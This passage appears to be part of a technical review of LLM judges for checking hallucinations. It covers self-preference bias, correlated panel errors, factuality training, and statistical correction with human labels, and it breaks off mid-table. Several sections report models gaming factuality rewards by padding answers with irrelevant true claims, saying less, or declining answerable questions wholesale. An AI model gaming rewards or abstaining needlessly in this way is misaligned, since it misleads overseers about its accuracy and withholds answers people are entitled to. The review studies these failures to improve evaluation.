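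Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers in maths, general knowledge and programming. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately. On maths, when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer, it was right to do so 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

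Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose a model judges its own answers against a rival's on 100 questions. The model is right and the rival wrong on 95, and the reverse is true on the other 5. If it chooses its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the 5, it is right 96% of the times it prefers its own answer, but it misses 80% of its own errors. That judge might be acceptable for ranking models, but it would be a poor verifier.

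Even the 86% may exaggerate self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this using cases in which the judge's own answer is worse than the rival's. It replaces the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and asks the judge to choose again. If the judge is just as likely to pick the other model's bad answer, its original choice reflects poor judgement and not self-preference. The paper repeats the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets.

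The table shows some of their results. The second column gives the average probability that the judge chose its own worse answer. The third column gives that figure minus the probability that the judge chose another model's worse answer.

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Self-preference left after the control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | No |
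| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 37.6% | 9.1 points | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B, truthfulness | 28.9% | 12.3 points | Yes |

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A lay summary on the conference website says instead that self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which can't be right if about half of the results remain significant.

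The control removed GPT-4's self-preference on news summaries, the kind of task that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was its own than when it was another model's. But self-preference remained significant for 7 of 11 judges on the knowledge questions and for all three judges tested on truthfulness. These tasks are the closest to checking for hallucinations, so the low average may understate self-preference in such checks.

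A judge might choose its own wrong answer because it has learned that falsehood, and reject another model's different mistake. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues also ran the comparison using only answers with the same mistake. The results were similar but less certain. None of the judges in these experiments is a current leading model, and some results are based on few cases, such as the figure for Qwen2.5 72B on maths, which comes from 20.

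### Changing the judge or its prompt

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family solely for evaluation. This prevents a judge from scoring its own text, but the paper warns that the bias may persist because models from different developers often train on much of the same material.

Hiding authorship from the judge takes little effort. It should remove the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove familiar wording or shared falsehoods. The prompt should also avoid phrases such as "your previous answer", since they identify the author too.

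Judging one quality at a time may reduce the bias further. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models. They then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. If a judge favours its own answer in such a pair, quality is unlikely to be the reason. They also subtracted a baseline, measured on pairs without the judge's own answers, to allow for its general style preferences. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more so. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

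That leaves more than two-thirds of the bias. The method also depends on two models to decide which answers are equally good, and people who checked difficult cases agreed with these decisions 79.8% of the time. The wording of the instructions may also matter. Tapwal and colleagues found that telling a judge to consider several criteria made it slightly more susceptible to padding.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a judge's bias towards its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found that it helped in some cases, but Qwen models tended to favour their own answers more. *Beyond the Surface* explores other approaches, which change the style of the answers or the data used in the later stages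 of the judge's training.

None of these changes gives the judge a fact it hasn't learned, so they don't help with falsehoods it shares with the generator.

### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges should cancel out individual errors, but only if the judges make different ones. The standard way to measure this comes from survey statistics. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error of n judges is then

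v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For independent judges it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five judges with an error correlation of r = 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this effective number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

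| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Kohli tested nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether a short text supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open, which is essentially the decision a grounding judge makes. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

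The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items. A simulation predicts about 94% if the judges had kept their individual error rates but made errors independently. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. On items where every judge was wrong, about half of the mistaken labels were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. In a grounding check, this shared tendency would produce unanimous false alarms.

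The best single judge did about as well as the panel in this test and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points in two similar ones. But finding the best judge requires labelled examples. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main test, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

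Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. Differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main test. Human annotators' errors are correlated too, though Kohli's effective numbers for them are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 across the three tests.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges that chose the better of two answers. The panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than ten independent votes. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models therefore reduces the correlation but doesn't eliminate it.

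A system that sends a claim to a person only when the judges disagree will miss the errors they all make. It should also send a random sample of the claims they all passed, since their agreement can't show how many of those are false.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Recalibration brings each judge's scores closer to those of other judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to do this for ten models that judged each other's answers. Before recalibration, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, although the most accurate judges could become slightly less accurate.

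The method works if the judges have different biases that partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most of the judges share a bias, recalibration may reinforce it. For example, if seven of nine judges have wrongly learned that the Eiffel Tower is made of steel, moving the other two towards the average makes the panel more consistent but less accurate.

A study of how models describe themselves suggests that judges from several developers can share a bias that people don't have. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models rated how well statements about typical chatbot behaviour described them. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then rated 2,500 replies that the 25 models gave to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of those replies.

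The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to and engage with a request, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Ordinary self-preference can't explain the result, because no judge rated models from its own developer. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain it either.

The evidence is weak, because the difference appeared on only one of five traits and was barely significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for multiple tests. Contreras calls it suggestive. On average across the five traits, the models' self-descriptions had little relation to the judges' ratings or the human ones. But if the result holds up, LLM judges would largely agree with a model's account of its own responsiveness, and only human ratings would show that the account was unreliable.

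## Can a model be trained to check itself, or does it learn to satisfy the checker?

Developers can train a model to check its own answers. In tests on short factual questions, this more than halved the share of wrong answers for most of the models, mainly because they learned to decline questions they would have got wrong. Developers can also train a model on the verdicts of an automatic fact-checker, which has made long answers more accurate in several experiments. But a model trained this way can also raise its score by saying less, adding true but irrelevant claims, or declining questions it could have answered.

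### Training on examples of checking

VeriFY, the method proposed in *Do I Really Know?*, trains a model on worked examples in which it questions its own answer. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened:

1. The model answers 1900.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a probing question that approaches the fact from another angle, such as "Which anniversary did Paris celebrate in the year the Eiffel Tower opened?"
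3. The model answers the probing question without seeing its first answer. It says the centenary of the French Revolution.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its reply in the prompt. It now says 1889.
5. The larger model compares 1900 with 1889 and labels the answers inconsistent, so the example ends with an abstention. If they had matched, it would have ended with the answer.

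After training, the model writes all these stages itself before it replies. The example ends with an abstention even though the second answer is right, so VeriFY mainly teaches a model to withhold wrong answers rather than correct them.

The researchers kept an example only if a right first answer led to a verdict of "consistent" or a wrong one to "inconsistent". If the model had said 1900 both times, they would have discarded the example, because it would have taught the model to approve a false date. The training data therefore contain no examples of the model catching an error it repeated. VeriFY may well miss such errors, as repeated sampling does.

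Training on a text makes a model more likely to produce it, so an example that contains "1900" could reinforce the mistake. To prevent this, VeriFY leaves false answers out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ log p(token, given everything before it)

Under "minimal masking", the sum skips every stage that contains a false answer. The false answer stays in the context, so the model learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. Across eight models, minimal masking raised the method's main score by only 0.5 to 1.8 points over no masking, so most of the benefit came from the examples themselves.

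### Hallucination F1

That main score is Hallucination F1, which compares a trained model with its original version. Let C be the share of questions the trained model gets right, X the share it gets wrong, and R the share it declines although the original model got them right. Then

precision = C / (C + X)

recall = C / (C + R)

Hallucination F1 = 2C / (2C + X + R)

A false answer and a needless abstention lower this score equally. The score in the last column of the table instead deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, following the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. The results are for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA.

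| Method | Right | Wrong | Needlessly declined | Hallucination F1 | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | – | 11.0 |
| Training the model to decline questions it got wrong | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 86.4 | 43.6 |
| Declining when sampled answers disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 90.4 | 40.1 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 90.6 | 50.7 |
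| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 91.1 | 45.2 |

VeriFY with minimal masking has the highest F1 in the table, but beats sampling by less than a point. With the heavier penalty for wrong answers, the version without masking does best.

The gap was much larger for Qwen2.5 3B, where VeriFY with minimal masking scored 82.0 and sampling 41.2. With sampling, the model declined 83% of the questions. The researchers observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often couldn't tell whether their own samples agreed, and suggested that sampling may need a more capable judge. The gap therefore partly reflects a weak version of the sampling method.

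All the tests used factoid questions and models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Training only on TriviaQA also improved results on other question sets, but many errors remained. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B's precision rose from 44.2% to 56.0%, so 44% of the answers it gave were still wrong. Training a model on examples from another model family also did not teach it when to abstain. Qwen2.5 7B still answered almost every question after training on examples from Gemma 2 9B, probably because the two models are uncertain about different things.

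Other methods train a model to correct its answers instead of withholding them. SCoRe, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for improving on its first attempt. Its main tests were in mathematics and programming. ReVISE trains a model in two stages, first to recognise faulty reasoning and then to revise it, using pairs of successful and failed attempts. It also focuses on reasoning tasks such as maths, where errors are easier to find than in facts recalled from memory.

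### Training on a fact-checker's verdicts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama models write several answers to each request, scored every answer automatically, and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. One version used FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. The other version used no outside source. For each claim, a model answered a matching question 20 times, and the share of replies in the largest group of equivalent answers was taken as the model's confidence in the claim.

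They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (log [p(w) / p₀(w)] − log [p(l) / p₀(l)]))

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. The model in training assigns an answer probability p, and the original model assigns it p₀. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

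The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

FActScore is the better training signal here because training on it increased the number of correct claims as well as reducing errors. Model confidence is easier to use in fields without good reference texts, but training on it can reinforce a falsehood that the model always repeats.

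To test whether the model had merely learned to exploit FActScore, Tian and colleagues also paid people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, a slightly larger gain than FActScore measured. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although both checks relied on Wikipedia and so would share its gaps and errors.

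Later methods made the training signal more specific. *FLAME* (2024) uses separate reward models for factuality and for following instructions, because a single score may give facts too little weight. *Mask-DPO* (2025) masks individual sentences so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

### Rewarding accurate long answers

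DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, which become less typical of the model as it changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and gets a reward for each.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, based the reward on VeriScore, a checker that extracts verifiable claims and looks for support in web search results. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported,

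reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F / (T + 1) rewards precision, and the logarithm rewards detail. B is meant to reward relevance, and is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

The main version used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. Across six sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original's in 54.4% of comparisons. DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o rated its answers better only 37.8% of the time.

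Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's. They compared this binary reward with two others on Qwen3 8B. The last row shows how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answers to a standard set of requests, adjusted for length.

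| | Original model | Score from an LLM judge | VeriScore | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 65.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Preferred by the judge | 54.7% | 55.0% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the LLM judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10. The binary reward reduced errors most and barely affected the quality ratings. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model was dropping mostly false claims.

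The binary reward doesn't penalize a false claim if no retrieved document contradicts it. If the documents don't mention the artists' letter about the Eiffel Tower, the false claim that the letter welcomed the project won't reduce the reward.

### How a reward can rise without better answers

The Eiffel Tower answer contains five claims, two of which are true. The table shows how some simple changes to it would affect its rewards, assuming the checker judges every claim correctly.

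| Version | Claims | True claims | F / (T + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Without the false claims | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Original plus five true statements about Paris | 10 | 7 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Only "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars" | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Padding the answer with facts about Paris nearly doubles F / (T + 1), although all three false claims remain. The increase of 0.30 is three times the most the relevance term can add when μ is 0.1. In general, adding a claim raises this part of the reward on average if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the current value of F / (T + 1).

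The binary reward doesn't increase with padding, but a single safe sentence gets the same reward as a full and accurate answer. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from saying very little. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 instead of 0.003 in one experiment, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its quality ratings fell.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured the effect of each part of their reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

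| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the least popular answers, because it had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this and lowered precision only slightly, but the problem returned when the researchers gave more weight to detail.

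Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their models trained on VeriScore also tended to write broad, obviously true statements in place of informative details. They then tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and the model produced true but less relevant statements. When they used a verifier's rating from 0 to 10 as the reward, the model learned to write in a style that the verifier rated highly.

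*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a more direct way to discourage padding and vagueness. Its reward estimates how complete an answer is by comparing it with a checklist of relevant facts prepared before training. A true statement about Paris would not count towards completeness unless it was on the list.

Training can also make a model's answers look more authoritative while they become less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning experiment in which the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. The reward wasn't a fact-checker, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about factuality training. Pan and colleagues found that a similar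 gap developed between a judge's scores and human ratings when a model rewrote essays in its prompt, without any training.

### When declining pays

A reward for abstaining sets how confident a model must be before it should answer. If a right answer earns r points, an abstention d and a wrong answer w, answering pays on average when the chance of being right is greater than

(d − w) / (r − w)

| Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
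|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed three-level reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, a method for short answers | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Under the binary reward, declining is never worse than answering, so only the KL penalty gives the model an incentive to answer. In the experiment with Qwen3 8B, that penalty was enough to preserve most of the right answers. On one set of questions about little-known subjects, the model declined 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

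Even a reward with a reasonable threshold can lead a model to decline too often. Many training methods sample several responses to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question and declines once. With the fixed three-level reward, the average is −0.875, so training strongly reinforces the abstention. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate early training. This can lead to what *KARL* calls an "abstention trap", where the model declines every time and stops learning because all its responses earn the same reward.

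Removing the incentive to abstain causes the opposite problem. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a two-level reward nearly eliminated abstention, while a three-level reward preserved it. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining can considerably reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

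### What an independent test reveals

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including FLAME, KnowRL and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Their results show why a test should count right answers among all questions, not only those the model attempts. On 500 short questions, the released KnowRL model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, about as its developers had reported, but this counts only the questions it attempted. The share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its right answers fell from nine to two.

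For the same reason, precision should be reported with the number of claims. FAITH, a method trained on short answers, had the highest precision on biographies (37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model), but its biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

When Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods, none substantially improved the model. However, they used less training than the original studies, which weakens this result as evidence against the methods. For example, they ran only about 11% of the original number of steps for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and trained only a small set of added parameters. A released model from FactAlign, another of the five methods, did improve on its original version in a direct comparison, with unsupported claims falling from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported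 claims rising from 30.5 to 32.4.

A test should also check relevance. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues increased with the number of true but irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model trained with this reward produced a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. Such claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The reward clearly favors padding, but this experiment doesn't show that training made padding more common.

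The checker that supplies the reward shouldn't also supply the final score, and the judge should come from another model family. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, but both stages followed VeriScore's procedure. A more independent test would also change the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

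Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore against human judgement. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward based on VeriScore would therefore penalise many claims that the evidence supports, and a model could learn to leave out true claims that VeriScore tends to reject.

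## What must people still check, and how well do they do it?

People still have three jobs when an LLM judge checks answers. They must decide what counts as grounded for the task, because the judge can only apply the rule in its prompt. They must label a sample of answers by hand, because there is no other way to know how often the judge is wrong. They must also read individual answers when a mistake would have serious consequences or the judge's verdict is uncertain. All three jobs take time, and people make mistakes in each.

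### Deciding what counts as grounded

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people discover what they want by grading outputs, so writing the rule first and grading afterwards doesn't quite work. They watched nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. GPT-4 suggested criteria for good output, and the participants edited the criteria and marked some outputs good or bad. EvalGen then chose the programs and judge prompts whose results best matched those marks.

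Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns.

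People can also agree on a written criterion but mean different things by it. Everyone wanted the output to contain no hashtags. One participant meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second participant.

The study was small and its task did not involve grounding, but rules about grounding seem just as likely to drift. A team might start by requiring the leaflet to support every claim about the Eiffel Tower. Then it reaches claim 4, which correctly says the tower was the world's tallest structure for about forty years, and decides to allow background knowledge. Its earlier labels on such claims now follow the old rule. One participant in the study knowingly marked an output bad to stay consistent with previous grades, and a grader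 who did that here would apply the old rule to new labels too. It is safer to settle the rule on a trial batch, regrade that batch, and test the judge on a fresh one.

### Correcting the judge's count

The share of answers that a judge flags is usually not the share that are ungrounded. It includes false alarms and leaves out the errors the judge missed:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

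Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The estimated share of ungrounded answers is then 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 143 are ungrounded. The judge flags 114 of them, along with 86 of the 857 grounded answers, for 200 flags in all.

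Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to LLM judges. They count correct answers rather than ungrounded ones, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version. They also show that the raw figure can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. With the judge above, it is too high when less than a third of the answers are ungrounded and too low when more than a third are. Improvements therefore look smaller than they are. If a developer cut the true rate from 30% to 10%, the raw figure would fall only from 31% to 17%.

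### How many labels does the correction need?

People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled answers, and a small sample gives rough estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Let f be the flagged rate among n answers that only the judge has seen, and r the estimated true rate. Let u and g be the numbers of ungrounded and grounded answers in the labelled sample. Then, roughly,

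variance = [f(1 − f)/n + r² × sens(1 − sens)/u + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/g] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of this.

With 10,000 judged answers and a random sample of 200 labelled ones, the estimate in the example is 14.3% plus or minus 6.4 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels, so even unlimited verdicts from the judge would only reduce the margin to 6.3 points. The margin also becomes very large as the judge's verdicts get closer to random guesses, because the denominator approaches zero.

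The mix of labels also affects the margin. Splitting the 200 labels evenly between ungrounded and grounded answers would widen it to 7.5 points, because in this example most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms on grounded answers. Lee and colleagues propose choosing the proportions from a small pilot batch of about ten labels of each kind. Their rule does no better here than a random sample, which already consists mostly of grounded answers.

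If people labelled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, they could estimate the true rate to within 4.8 points, which is better than the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a better estimate than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. For a judge at 90% on both, the true rate must lie between roughly 17% and 83%.

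None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons. A good generator makes the condition harder to meet, because few of its answers are ungrounded.

### What prediction-powered inference adds

The correction formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of the true rate. In its basic form, people label a random sample, calculate the judge's rate minus their own on that sample, and subtract the result from the judge's rate on everything else.

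Suppose people find that 29 of 200 answers (14.5%) are ungrounded, while the judge flags 42 of the same 200 (21%) and 20% of the other 10,000. The judge overcounted by 6.5 points on the sample, so the estimated rate of ungrounded answers is 20 − 6.5 = 13.5%.

A refined version, known as PPI++, decides how much weight w to give the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

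A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 14.0%. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human labels.

The table compares the methods for the judge in the example, with 10,000 unlabelled answers and a true rate of 14.3%. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

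| Labelled answers | Labels alone | Correction formula | Basic prediction-powered inference | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

This ordering is expected with large samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference then has a smaller variance than the correction formula. For yes-or-no verdicts, they show that its best-weighted version matches the most efficient estimator they derive.

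Tests on real data give broadly similar results. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) covers four sets of short texts in English and German. On average, two methods for correcting model labels came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels alone, though the better method was less consistent. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), prediction-powered inference ranked models using human labels for only 5% of the items. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking on hard science questions and 0.79 on competition maths.

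The correction formula's one real advantage is that it still works when the labelled sample and the test set contain different shares of ungrounded answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. If a team built its labelled sample to be half ungrounded, in order to study the judge's mistakes, the judge would flag 45% of that sample, 5 points too few. Basic prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the 20% that the judge flagged in the test set and report 25%, while the correction formula would still give the true figure of 14.3%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a fresh random sample from the answers under test.

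### How many labels can a judge save?

In the table, 200 labels with the best weight are worth about 316 without the judge, a saving of just over a third. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, proves that this kind of saving has a ceiling. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the labels count for at most

1 / (1 − c²)

times their number, where c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example, c² is 0.375 and the multiplier is 1.6. When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the generator is right, c² can't exceed 0.5, and the multiplier can't exceed 2. No unbiased method that draws its labels at random can do better.

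In the experiments, the multiplier was often well below 2. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge return a probability instead of a verdict raised the multiplier a little, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The judges are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models people use.

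The ceiling depends on checking being about as hard as answering, which is roughly true when a judge checks facts from memory. Comparing a claim with a short document is often much easier than writing the answer, so a judge may save more than half of the labels there. The ceiling also applies to human labels of doubtful quality, so if crowd workers are right less often than the generator, their labels can replace at most half of the experts' work.

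### Why each generator needs its own error rates

A judge can miss more of the errors made by a related model, so its sensitivity varies from one generator to another. Suppose two generators both produce 14.3% ungrounded answers, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for both. The judge catches 80% of generator A's errors but only 40% of generator B's, because B is closely related to the judge.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
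|---|---|---|
| True rate | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Flagged by the judge | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| Corrected with each generator's own rates | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The raw verdicts make B look 5.7 points better than A. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A widens this false gap to 8.2 points. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, and does so more when the judge is weaker.

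Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which shared error rates made the better model look far worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large judged their answers, with these results:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
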